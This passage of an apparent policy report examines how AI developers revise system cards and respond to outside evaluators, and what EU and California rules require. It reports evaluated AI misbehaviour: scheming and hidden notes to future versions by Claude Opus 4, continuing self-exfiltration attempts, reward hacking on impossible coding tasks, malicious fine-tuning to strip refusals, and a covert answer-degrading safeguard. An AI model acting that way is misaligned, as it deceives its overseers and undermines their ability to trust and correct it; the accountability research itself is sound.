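METR recommends that readers use the original reviews because they assess the reports "as originally received". Another reason to prefer them is that the public can read the texts they assess. They also show how well Anthropic had presented its evidence before outsiders pointed out mistakes. METR put the executive summaries of the original reviews on its web pages, so people who don't open the full documents see its criticism of the published text.

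The two updated reviews have different weaknesses. Readers cannot check METR's judgement of the revised sabotage report because neither organisation has published the 3 March text that METR reviewed. For the R&D section, METR had no revised text to review, so it took the published section, assumed that Anthropic would make two changes, and removed the corresponding issues.

METR was open about this assumption, stating it in a footnote on the first page and explaining both expected changes in the appendix. A careful reader can take the updated review to mean that METR would withdraw these two objections if Anthropic made these two corrections. But METR writes in the summary, "We did not have any issues with Anthropic's presentation of the available evidence", and mentions only in a footnote there that this depends on a future revision. Someone who quoted that sentence alone would give Anthropic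 credit for a correction that it may never have made.

As in March, METR allowed for differences in exact wording. This is reasonable for many edits, but here the objection was about the wording of a single sentence. Anthropic could have written, for example, that no participant who directly answered the question believed the model met the threshold. That would have been accurate, but readers would not have learned that one person failed to answer after first giving a more worrying response. METR could not have decided whether to accept this sentence without seeing it.

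METR also repeated its promise to conduct a further review if the public text differed materially from what it expected. The promise does not cover a revision that never appears, and METR set no date by which it would check, so the update can remain "expected" indefinitely. Between 9 and 13 May, METR moved this explanation from the main text of its page to a footnote without changing the wording or noting the move. The move is harmless in itself, but readers now have to follow the footnote to learn that the updated review depends on changes Anthropic had not yet made.

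METR was right to publish without waiting for Anthropic. Otherwise, its criticism of the sabotage report might still have been private in July. But METR could have made that criticism public with the original review alone, by marking the two issues that Anthropic was expected to fix and leaving its ratings unchanged until it had read the new text.

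## Changes made after outside testing: OpenAI's gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4

The public knows about most of the corrections to Anthropic's 2026 reports only because METR described them. In two cases from 2025, the developers themselves disclosed what outsiders had recommended or found and how they responded. OpenAI listed the advice it had taken from a review of one of its testing methods, and some that it had rejected. Anthropic published an outside group's recommendation against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, and explained why it thought the released version was better.

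### OpenAI's list of recommendations

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller companion as open-weight models, which means that anyone can download them and train them further. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot add protections to such a model later or take it back. (It avoided the term "system card" because other people would build the systems around these models.)

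An attacker could retrain gpt-oss-120b to be more dangerous, so OpenAI tried this itself. It trained copies of the model to comply with unsafe requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and in attacking computer systems. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) calls this method "malicious fine-tuning". OpenAI concluded that even these copies did not reach "High" capability, a danger level defined in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks.

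OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data and tests, and could question the paper's authors for an hour. The results in that draft came from a different model, o4-mini. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments after the review, so it could still change their design in response to the reviewers' advice.

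The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI reports that it acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had labelled highly urgent. Some of these led only to clearer writing, such as a statement of how much computing power, expertise and data OpenAI assumed a poorly funded attacker would have. Others changed the tests or the analysis of their results. OpenAI replaced an outdated virology test, tried stronger supporting software in the cyber tests, and separated refusals from wrong answers, since refusals can make a model look less capable than it is.

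The most substantial change concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which a model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. METR therefore thought that OpenAI's decision on whether to class a model as High might depend on this one test. But ProtocolQA uses published procedures, which a model may have seen in training. OpenAI added a similar test based on 52 procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that were not available online. Every model scored below the threshold OpenAI had set for the new test, so OpenAI's conclusion depended less on ProtocolQA.

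OpenAI also explains why it did not adopt three of the highly urgent recommendations:

| Recommendation | OpenAI's reason for not adopting it |
|---|---|
| In every test, let the model make several attempts and use the best | It had done some of this work elsewhere and expected little gain from rerunning everything |
| Stop using ProtocolQA to decide whether a model is High | The test is imperfect, but dropping it would leave a major gap, and wider changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release |
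| Compare open and closed models in a way that accounts for closed models' refusals | In past tests, closed models had almost never refused the harmless stand-in tasks, so the comparison would reveal little |

These reasons are short but specific enough for another expert to dispute. OpenAI did not adopt eight other recommendations, and it does not say what they were or give its reasons.

According to METR (2025), OpenAI's guidelines also limited the reviewers to suggesting additional tests and better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, and OpenAI had to be able to carry out each suggestion within 14 business days. If the list leaves out a longer project, such as a six-month laboratory study, that doesn't mean the reviewers thought it unnecessary.

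### Where METR's account differs

METR published its account in October, eleven weeks after the model card. METR had made 17 of the recommendations, 6 of them highly urgent. It writes that OpenAI reported adopting 9, but its table of implemented recommendations adds up to 8.

The totals are also inconsistent. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other two reviewers made 5. Even if all 5 were highly urgent, the highly urgent total would be 11, but OpenAI reports 12. Perhaps OpenAI split or combined some recommendations when counting. The differences are small, but outsiders cannot resolve them because neither organisation published the full set.

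The more important disagreement is about how OpenAI decides whether a model is High. METR had asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI lists this recommendation as implemented, writing that it "clarified the preparedness criteria". METR considers it only partially addressed. For example, OpenAI has not published which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. OpenAI told METR that it makes these decisions through "a holistic process" that also considers threats and safeguards, which is consistent with its framework.

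METR raised the point again after reading the published paper. OpenAI replied that it did have "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds fixed before testing. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Without the thresholds, an outsider can check that gpt-oss-120b scored below experts on a particular test, but not how close it came to being rated High.

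METR was more lenient about another recommendation, which asked for graphs showing how the model's scores on the biology and cyber tests rise with more computation. OpenAI says it added them for both subjects. METR found them for only one test but still counted the recommendation as implemented, so its count includes some partly implemented recommendations.

METR had found further evidence about the criteria but could not publish it. While discussing OpenAI's response on this point in its original post, METR mentioned differences between the draft and published versions of the paper. METR had agreed to let OpenAI review and approve the post, and OpenAI asked it to remove the mention because the company treats drafts as confidential. METR did so and disclosed the deletion in a footnote, calling it a "material edit" and saying its conclusions had not changed.

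That footnote is valuable because it shows that the text changed somewhere relevant to the main dispute, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI removed a clear criterion, added a vague one or made a harmless change. In its 2026 reviews of Anthropic, METR could at least quote the objections it had withdrawn.

### What the list adds to "addressed"

If OpenAI had written only that outside experts had reviewed its method and that it had addressed their most urgent concerns, readers would not have known that it had declined half of the recommendations. The statement would have been partly defensible, since METR says that OpenAI "at least partially addressed" all six of its highly urgent recommendations. But "addressed" would have covered changes as different as a new biology test, a paragraph about attackers' resources and a set of criteria that METR still finds unclear.

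Because OpenAI listed its responses separately, METR could publicly contradict one of them. METR's account is even more useful for several items because METR identifies where in the paper OpenAI made the change, so readers can judge whether it is good enough.

The list does not show whether the reviewers accepted the result. A reviewer can have half its suggestions adopted and still think the experiment too weak to support the conclusion. OpenAI says it engaged the reviewers to "independently review and validate" the method, but it does not report an overall verdict from any of them. METR did not assess the model's abilities as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should release it. The published record therefore does not fully support the word "validate", at least for METR.

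SecureBio also tested gpt-oss-120b and found that a maliciously fine-tuned copy generally did better on biology tasks than DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open model available at the time. This mattered because OpenAI wanted to know whether its release would give attackers something they could not already download. SecureBio's result went out of date before publication, even though OpenAI reports no change to the model, because other companies released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI found these competitive with its own model, which supported its conclusion that the release would not significantly increase the biological abilities available in open models.

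That conclusion would have been harder to defend with SecureBio's result alone. OpenAI disclosed the sequence and said that the later comparison was internal, so readers can see which evidence came from outside the company.

### Apollo's advice about an early Opus 4

For Claude Opus 4, the model itself changed. Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot for sabotage and deception. Apollo tests for what it calls scheming by placing models in invented situations where they can pursue a goal by deceiving or working against the people in charge. It found that the snapshot schemed more than any frontier model it had studied before. Apollo did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming, but advised against deploying it "either internally or externally".

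Anthropic included this advice in the system card when it released Opus 4 in May 2025. The phrase "the early Claude Opus 4 snapshot" appears in square brackets in almost every sentence of the quoted findings, so anyone who copies a sentence is likely to copy the limitation too. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported that the advice concerned an early version.

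Anthropic replied that its own staff had seen much the same behaviour. It attributed Apollo's results largely to how readily the snapshot obeyed harmful system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model before users talk to it. While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset and made several other changes to training.

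This explanation is much better than a statement that Anthropic had "addressed Apollo's concerns", because it gives a probable cause and a remedy without claiming that everything was fixed. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic reports that the final model still tended to continue an escape from the company's servers if it believed one was already under way, because Anthropic had started training against this only very late.

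The card is weakest on whether the remedy worked in Apollo's tests, since Anthropic says it has no results from them for the final model. Anthropic believed the final model's behaviour in such situations was "now roughly in line with other deployed models", based partly on similar situations in its own automated audit, in which one AI model probes another. It does not explain why Apollo did not repeat its tests before the release.

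Readers of the card can therefore conclude that an outside group found a serious problem in an early version, and that Anthropic changed the training and saw an improvement in its own tests. The card contains no outside confirmation of that improvement. The statement "Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4 before release" would be true in a sense, but misleading, because Apollo tested only the early version, which did badly, and not the released model.

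### The retest after release

Apollo did test the released model. Four weeks after the release, with Anthropic's permission, it compared the two versions in *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025). It used seven tests in two settings. In one setting, the model receives instructions to pursue a goal above everything else. In the other, it receives the goal without those instructions or, in one test, no goal.

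Without the pressure, the released model schemed about half as often as the snapshot. It did better on five tests and worse on one, and the overall difference was statistically significant. With the pressure, it did better on four and worse on three, and Apollo found no significant overall change.

So later training reduced the problem in only one setting, and even there the released model schemed more often than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models that Apollo had tested. This counts against Anthropic's belief that Opus 4 was roughly in line with other deployed models, although it may still have been in line with other companies' models. Apollo notes that it had not yet tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro when it called the snapshot's rates much higher than those of previous models.

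The pattern also doesn't quite fit Anthropic's explanation. If the snapshot schemed mainly because it obeyed its instructions too readily, one might expect the largest improvement in the tests with the most forceful instructions. Anthropic could answer that it had trained the model to resist harmful instructions, whereas some of the goals in Apollo's tests, such as expanding renewable energy, were harmless in themselves. The comparison cannot settle this question, which readers had no way to raise from the card alone.

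One of the behaviors Apollo found also persisted after the extra training. Apollo had reported in the card that the snapshot left hidden notes for future versions of itself. It later saw the released model leave notes for its successor too, though Apollo did not consider the example it gave concerning by itself. To list Apollo's findings one by one and record whether each still applied, Anthropic would have needed this information before publishing the card.

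This does not establish that Anthropic should have withheld the model. Apollo wrote that its tests mix what a model can do with what it tends to do, and that they are a difficult basis for recommendations about real use. Apollo was also unsure whether its original advice had been too cautious, because it didn't know how Anthropic had trained the snapshot or what protections the company planned.

Apollo thought people had sometimes misunderstood its advice, and suggested wording it would have preferred. In the new wording, Apollo recommends finding the source of the scheming and doing more safety training before deployment. Anthropic had done at least some of both, so its release looks less like a rejection of outside advice under this wording. But Apollo's new wording still doesn't recommend a retest before release, the step most likely to show whether the training had worked.

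Anthropic revised the system card on 16 July and 2 September 2025, after Apollo published the comparison. In the September copy, Anthropic still says it has no results from these tests for the final model. That was presumably accurate in May, and a link to Apollo's comparison would have been enough to update it.

### How later releases describe the tested version

Apollo now keeps a public list, *Scheming research*, of the models it has tested before release. Its descriptions of what it tested vary in precision:

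| Model | What Apollo says it tested |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | "an early Opus 4 snapshot" |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | "a model snapshot" |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | "a checkpoint" |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | "a near-final checkpoint", representative of the model |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking (March 2026) | "a near-final checkpoint" |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | "a representative final checkpoint" |
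| Meta's Muse Spark (May 2026) | No version mentioned |

"Near-final" is more informative than "a checkpoint", but it doesn't show what the developer changed afterwards. Anthropic made some of its changes to Opus 4 very late in training, so a near-final version can still lack something important. "Representative" is a stronger claim, because somebody must have judged that the remaining differences did not matter. Apollo does not say in the list who made that judgement or how. It also doesn't give a date or identifier for any of the checkpoints, either of which would let a reader match the test to a particular version.

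In the system card for Opus 4.6, every evaluation refers to the final, publicly available snapshot unless the card specifies otherwise, so readers have to watch for exceptions. For many tests of dangerous abilities, Anthropic reports the highest score from any snapshot. This is cautious because it makes the released model look at least as capable as any version tested. It would work less well for tests like Apollo's, where a high score from an early snapshot may reflect a fault that the developer has since removed.

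Testing only the final version would avoid the mismatch, but it would give the developer less time to fix what the testers found. Apollo now argues in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) that tests of the final checkpoint will not be enough to judge the risk of scheming, and that outsiders should also examine intermediate checkpoints, training data and the developer's response to warning signs. With such access to Opus 4, Apollo might have found the missing dataset itself and could have checked whether restoring it changed the results.

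## Changelogs in published system cards

A developer can replace a published system card at any time. Anthropic usually records its changes in a changelog on the page after the cover. The Claude Opus 4.6 changelog has nine entries, dated 6 February to 6 March 2026, and most give both the old text and the new.

### The Opus 4.6 card, entry by entry

Anthropic lists the entries by date and does not separate minor edits from important ones. The last column of this table is an attempt to do so:

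| Date | What Anthropic changed | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | "OSWorld" to "OSWorld-Verified" throughout | Wording |
| 6 February | "Model card" to "system card" on one page | Wording |
| 6 February | Capital letters in footnotes | Wording |
| 10 February | Links to the newly published sabotage risk report | Wording |
| 10 February | MMMU-Pro score, from 70.7% to 70.6% | Corrected result |
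| 10 February | "All future models" to "all future frontier models" in a promise | Changed commitment |
| 17 February | Humanity's Last Exam score with tools, from 53.1% to 53.0% | Corrected result |
| 6 March | BrowseComp score for a single agent, from 83.97% to 83.73% | Corrected result |
| 6 March | BrowseComp score for several agents together, from 86.81% to 86.57% | Corrected result |

The first entry is slightly more than a wording change because OSWorld-Verified is a revised version of OSWorld, a test of how well a model operates a computer. A reader who saw only the shorter name might have compared scores from two different tests.

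All four corrected scores went down, none by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Anthropic gives no reason for the MMMU-Pro correction, but it made the other three after improving how it detects cheating. BrowseComp, for example, asks a model to find obscure facts on the web, where it may come across leaked answers to the test.

Anthropic handled the two BrowseComp scores differently. For the single agent, the new method found three more answers that the model had reached in an unintended way, and Anthropic marked them wrong without rerunning the questions. For the group of agents, it found eleven. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the agents still got eight right. The single agent may therefore have lost a point or two that it could have earned without the leaks, but the difference is tiny. Anthropic also admits that it rechecked only the best single-agent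 configuration, so the lower points on the card's graph of score against computation presumably still depend on the older method.

This is a good entry because it shows the cause and size of the correction and what Anthropic left unchecked. But it concerns three answers in a web-search test of more than a thousand questions. The changelog has no correction to a safety claim in the same card, that none of the 16 employees Anthropic surveyed believed Opus 4.6 could fully automate entry-level research. METR later found that one of the 16 answers was missing. The last changelog entry dates from the day METR began reviewing that evidence, so Anthropic may not yet have noticed the problem, but no later entry can be found.

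### The added word "frontier"

In the first version of the card, Anthropic said it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for "all future models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". On 10 February it added "frontier" before "models".

The second wording appears to narrow the promise. Suppose Anthropic releases a cheaper model that is better than Opus 4.5 but not as good as the company's best. Under the first wording, Anthropic would have to publish a report, but under the second it could argue that the cheaper model is not a frontier model. Anthropic draws this distinction in the card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the model as the most capable of its class but not an advance on the company's "capability frontier".

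Anthropic says it made the edit to accurately reflect the commitment in the Opus 4.5 card. If so, the commitment never changed, and Anthropic had only misquoted it. That would be a sound reason, and anyone can check it against the earlier card. The edit probably had little practical effect, because later that month Anthropic rewrote its policy and moved to publishing risk reports on a schedule.

Anthropic quotes both versions in the changelog, so a reader who reads all of it will see the change. But the change is the last of three items for that day, after some new links and a correction of a tenth of a percentage point, and nothing marks it as a different kind of edit. Someone who turns straight to the passage is less likely to notice it, because the paragraph has a dated note about the link to the sabotage report but none about the added word. People who read the card in its first few days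 had no particular reason to reread it.

### Corrections that changed a conclusion

In other cards, short entries cover much larger changes. Anthropic published its card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May 2025 without a changelog. On 16 July it added one that listed a new footnote 28 and some minor formatting corrections, "e.g. changed a semicolon to a comma". Anthropic described the punctuation change but not the content of the footnote.

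On 2 September Anthropic added that it had fixed "incorrect evaluation numbers" for a test called Claude Code Impossible Tasks. The test measures reward hacking, which means meeting the literal requirements of a task while defeating its purpose. Anthropic gave its models programming tasks they could not properly solve, for example because a check on the code contained a bug. It recorded how often a model faked a solution, with and without an instruction to report the problem instead.

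Anthropic first reported that, with the instruction, the cheating rate was 5% for Opus 4 and 10% for Sonnet 4. The corrected rates were 19% and 7%, so Opus 4 cheated almost three times as often as the smaller model, rather than half as often.

Anthropic corrected the numbers in the table and explains them in a footnote, but it did not correct the caption. In the September version, the caption still says that Opus 4 "performed best" on this test and suggests that it may be easier to steer than Sonnet 4. The caption also says the instruction reduced cheating by "over 9×" for Opus 4 and 4.5× for Sonnet 4, but the corrected figures give reductions of about 2.7× and 7.3×. Readers who rely on the caption will draw the wrong conclusion.

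The correction was also late. Anthropic notes that it had published the right numbers on 5 August in its *System Card Addendum* (2025) for a different model, Opus 4.1. The main card kept the wrong figures for another four weeks.

A one-word correction can also matter. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic changed the alignment risk rating in the summary of its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from "low" to "very low", to match the card's detailed section. Alignment risk is the risk that a model acts in ways the company did not intend. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two versions of one model, and Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general use. The changelog lists this correction just before an item about a broken link.

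An independent website still has the 11 June text, in which Anthropic (2026) called the risk "low" in the summary but "very low" in a later section. This copy supports the explanation for lowering the published rating two weeks after release, a change that might otherwise make an outsider suspicious. Anthropic treats the two terms as separate ratings, since it deliberately raised the risk from "very low" to "low" in its August risk report. Anyone who quoted the uncorrected summary in June would therefore have given a rating that Anthropic did not adopt until August.

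The revised risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, contains a change much like the one in the Northfield example. On 10 April 2026 Anthropic edited the report to "clarify" that its red-teaming had covered one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. "Clarify" understates the change, because the original passage could have led readers to believe that Anthropic had tested the whole system. Anthropic has left the 7 April version online, so readers can compare the two passages and judge how misleading the first one was.

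### Corrections about outside groups

Anthropic also corrected the Mythos Preview system card, one day after its date of 7 April, by removing a quotation that it had attributed to Mythos Preview but that came from Opus 4.6. The changelog does not identify the quotation. A journalist who had already used a quotation from that section would have to find the first version of the card to learn whether it was the one removed.

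Another entry from the same day concerns external review more directly. Anthropic corrected the card's account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group that assessed the model's welfare, to match "the most recent version of their report". In most of the cases so far, the developer changed its text after the reviewers had finished. This card was already out of date when it was published because the reviewers had revised their report.

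Anthropic does not say which findings it corrected, or whether the newer findings were more or less favourable. This omission is odd because the list mentions two typing errors in model names, and one more line would have been enough to explain the changed findings. To learn what Eleos changed its mind about, if anything, a reader has to compare two versions of a card more than two hundred pages long.

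Two days after the date on the Fable 5 card, Anthropic added a note saying that CAIS had contributed to one of the virology tests. The first version had left this out, so readers would have thought Anthropic did more of the evaluation itself than it had.

### A safeguard that changed along with its description

Most of these edits corrected only the text of a card, but with Fable 5, Anthropic also changed the product. The model had a safeguard against people using it to develop competing frontier models. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic wrote in the first version of the card that the model would still answer such requests, but less effectively, and that this would be "not visible to the user". The company's other safeguards openly passed a request to a weaker model.

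The original passage survives in quotations. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes it, including the methods Anthropic planned to use, such as secretly modifying the user's prompt or altering the model's internal activity while it worked. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Critics objected that a tool should either do what they asked or tell them it wouldn't. Anthropic backed down within days. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes its statement to WIRED: "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the ..."

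On 11 June Anthropic rewrote the card to describe a safeguard that sends the request to an Opus model instead. In an unusually thorough changelog entry, it explained that the safeguard itself had changed and listed four edits with their section numbers. Anthropic also kept its discussion of the welfare concerns raised by the first safeguard, and labelled it as referring to the earlier version.

Anthropic does not mention in the entry that the first safeguard worked without notifying the user, which was the reason for the whole dispute. It also records that it removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the old safeguard because it was "no longer relevant", but does not summarise the footnote. The footnote is no longer relevant to new users, but someone who relied on Fable 5's answers in its first days might well want to know what it contained.

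### A change visible only in the redline

Clear cases of a developer editing a system card without recording the edit are hard to find. This is weak evidence that they are rare, because to notice such an edit, someone must have kept the old file and compared it with the new one. The best-documented complaint about an unrecorded edit concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) according to how dangerous they might be. Anthropic promised to define the fourth level by the time it had a model at the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with the third level's protections, as a precaution. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the journalist Lovely (2025) pointed out that the current policy did not define the fourth level and no longer included the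 promise to do so.

An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and said that an October 2024 revision had redefined the levels as increasingly strict sets of protections, which the company did not have to define in advance. The spokesperson added that old versions of the policy were on the website, with descriptions of the major changes, and rejected the idea that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, since the board has to approve each revision. After the article came out, Anthropic also said that the current policy did contain capability thresholds for the fourth level. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations".

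The descriptions on the version page did not mention the abandoned promise, but the redline that Anthropic linked from the same page did. Lovely added this to the article after publication and recorded the addition in a note near the top. So a journalist writing about this exact change seems to have missed the company's record of it at first.

The word "quietly" is therefore only partly fair. Anthropic had disclosed the change, but where few people would look unless they already suspected something. A redline gives every edit the same weight, so readers need a summary to direct them to the important ones. The summary has to include changes that weaken a commitment, which developers least want to advertise. Anthropic did better by this standard with the Opus 4.6 card, whose changelog quoted the altered commitment.

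Lovely suggested that Anthropic flag any change significant enough to need approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company set up to hold itself accountable. This would not help much, because the rule might flag almost every change. According to the policy sentence that the spokesperson cited, the board consults the trust about changes to the policy in general.

### Whether old versions stay available

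Anthropic gives each version of a card its own web address and has left several old versions online, including the original Claude 4 and Sonnet 5 cards and the 10 February version of the Opus 4.6 card. Outsiders can check its changelogs only because these versions are still available. But the changelogs in the Claude 4, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Fable 5 cards do not link to the versions they replaced, and the addresses are long strings of letters and numbers that nobody could guess. When the Claude 4 card came out, Willison linked to the PDF because he could find no web page for it.

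The old files also contain no notice that a newer version exists. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, an assessment from December 2025, cites two addresses for the Claude 4 card, one of which leads to the original May 2025 version. This probably did no harm, because the assessors were using the card for information about training data, which none of the listed corrections affected. But a reader who followed that link to learn about reward hacking would find the wrong rate of 5% for Opus 4, three months after Anthropic had corrected it. A line on the first page of the old file, pointing to the current one, would prevent this.

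Anthropic sometimes adds dated notes to ordinary web pages too. On 10 August, it recorded at the end of its Sonnet 5 launch post that the introductory price had become permanent (Anthropic, 2026).

The habits of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are much harder to describe, because there does not seem to be a published comparison of how they mark revisions to their cards or whether they keep the old versions. Abraham and Bucknall's findings on release notes are not encouraging, but those notes cover models and services, and a company that is careless with them could still be careful with its cards. Anthropic's long list of mistakes does not show that its cards are worse than other companies', because a card with no changelog may never have needed a correction, or its developer may have corrected it without telling anyone.

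### What outside archives can detect

Outside archives can help with the second possibility. The basic method is to download a document regularly, keep each copy and compare it with the last. An archive can show that a file changed, narrow down when, and preserve text the developer has replaced, as with the June summary of the Fable 5 card. It is much less useful for judging whether a change matters.

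ConductAtlas is a commercial service that monitors the documents of more than 350 companies and other platforms. Its record *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026) reports 251 modified sentences between the copies it took on 8 and 14 July. According to the record, the edits were mostly to spacing, punctuation and page numbering, and the safety findings did not appear to have changed. The notable addition was a changelog with a 10 July entry about BrowseComp, which gave instructions for reproducing the test through Anthropic's public interface.

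The way software reads PDFs could explain such a high number. A PDF stores the positions of letters on a page, and software has to reconstruct the sentences from them, so two exports of the same words can have different spaces or line breaks. If Anthropic put the new changelog on its own page near the front, as it has in other cards, every later page number went up by one. Any sentence that crosses a page break may then contain a different page number, and the software will count it as modified.

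Even so, the figure of 251 is hard to interpret. ConductAtlas (2026) states on its comparison page that the two files are PDFs and "cannot be text-compared". It does not explain how it counted modified sentences or concluded that the findings were the same. The hashes it publishes for the two files differ, which is good evidence that Anthropic replaced the file, but changing a single comma would also produce a different hash. ConductAtlas dates the update to 14 July, when it noticed the change, although Anthropic's own entry is from four days earlier.

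A record about OpenAI shows a different kind of overcounting. ConductAtlas (2026) reported that OpenAI "revised the GPT-5 System Card" on 5 September 2026, with two modified sentences, but both were in the list of suggested articles at the bottom of the web page. OpenAI had published a new article, which pushed the oldest one off the list. ConductAtlas added that the safety assessment was unaffected. It also said the new link replaced one to an article called "Path to Astra", but that link is still in ConductAtlas's own copy of the later page, one place further down.

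An archive can also miss a change. ConductAtlas counted only 14 sentences on that page, so it was evidently monitoring a short web page about the card, not the card itself. If OpenAI had rewritten a chapter of the full document without changing the short page, ConductAtlas would have recorded no change.

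## What laws, codes and company policies require

Few rules require developers to record their edits, which is partly why outsiders have to compare old and new files. The strictest rule is European, and the record it produces goes mainly to a regulator. California and New York require developers to explain important changes to their safety policies, but not corrections to a system card. Anthropic wrote its own detailed rules about outside reviewers and can change them.

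### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models. A company can meet some of them by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. The code's chapter on severe risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is for providers of the most advanced models. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

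A company that signs the code writes two kinds of document. Its Framework describes how it manages severe risks in general. A Model Report describes a particular model, its tests and safeguards, and why the company considers the risk acceptable, so it covers roughly what a system card and a risk report cover together.

Measure 7.6 requires every updated Model Report to contain a changelog "describing how and why the Model Report has been updated", with a version number and the date of the change. Measure 1.3 requires the same for any update to the Framework. A redline alone would not be enough, because it doesn't explain why the text changed. An entry like the one in the Claude 4 system card, which announced a new footnote 28 without describing its content, would also fall short.

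A company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for accepting the risk. The code makes this test less vague than other rules about material changes by requiring the company to list, in the original report, the foreseeable conditions under which its case would no longer hold. If one of them comes true, the company has grounds for an update. Northfield's case depended on a monitor that checks everything its model does, so it would have had to list a gap in the monitoring. The engineer's discovery would then have counted as material by Northfield's own account.

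Other grounds for updating a report include serious incidents, better test methods, and changes in what the model can do. If the company deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish updating the report before releasing the changed version. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model hasn't changed. These rules would make the silent updates that Abraham and Bucknall describe much harder to hide from the regulator.

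Under the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a company must send its full report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, and may redact only what national security law requires. It must send updates within five business days of giving them final approval. The company has to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". It can remove sensitive commercial information from that summary, and the chapter doesn't require it to mark what it removed or to publish the report's changelog.

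The code also requires outside evaluators to test the model, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or the company has searched early and found nobody qualified. In the Model Report, the company must explain why it chose the evaluators, what access they had, and whether and how their findings influenced its decision to release the model. It must also include any available reports from the evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. The AI Office can then compare the company's account with the evaluators'. In the gpt-oss case, the public could make this comparison only because METR published its own account.

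After releasing a model, the company must also normally give an adequate number of outside testers free access to the most capable version on the market. This would make retests like Apollo's of Claude Opus 4 much easier to arrange. Except in unusual cases, the company can't delay publication of the testers' findings by more than 30 business days. The code has no equivalent protection for people who review documents, as METR did.

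The European Commission chapter sets no penalty for a missing changelog. The code is only one way of complying with the AI Act, so any penalty would have to come from the Act.

### California's SB 53

California's law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill a "light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

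The main rules are in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risk, and review it at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new framework and a justification for the change within 30 days.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that SB 53 does not define "material modification". From 2027, a state department will recommend updates each year, but only to the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. The law also does not require a redline, a list of edits or a link to the old framework. A developer could therefore justify the changes it wants to discuss and leave readers to find the rest. In the dispute over the promise that Anthropic dropped from its policy, the redline contained evidence missing from the company's summary.

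The law requires a developer that releases a new or "substantially modified" model to publish a transparency report, and a system card can serve as one. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The law does not require the developer to give the evaluators' names, the dates of their work or the version they examined. A report might therefore comply whether it says "Apollo Research tested an early snapshot" or "Apollo Research tested the model".

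The section also has no procedure for correcting a report. A developer must publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified model, and it explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. Anthropic corrected the cheating rates for Opus 4 without changing the model, so a similar correction today would not by itself require a new report.

A developer may redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the redacted information for five years. The retention rule covers only redacted information. If Northfield had redacted its sentence about the monitor, it would have had to keep the original wording until 2031, but because it rewrote the sentence, it could delete the old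 draft the same day.

The strongest protection against a false claim of review is probably the ban on "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. "This report was externally reviewed" could well count as a statement about managing risk. But the ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Northfield might be able to rely on this exception if nobody there had thought about the sentence when the text changed. Its defence would be much weaker if the institute had complained and Northfield had left the sentence in place.

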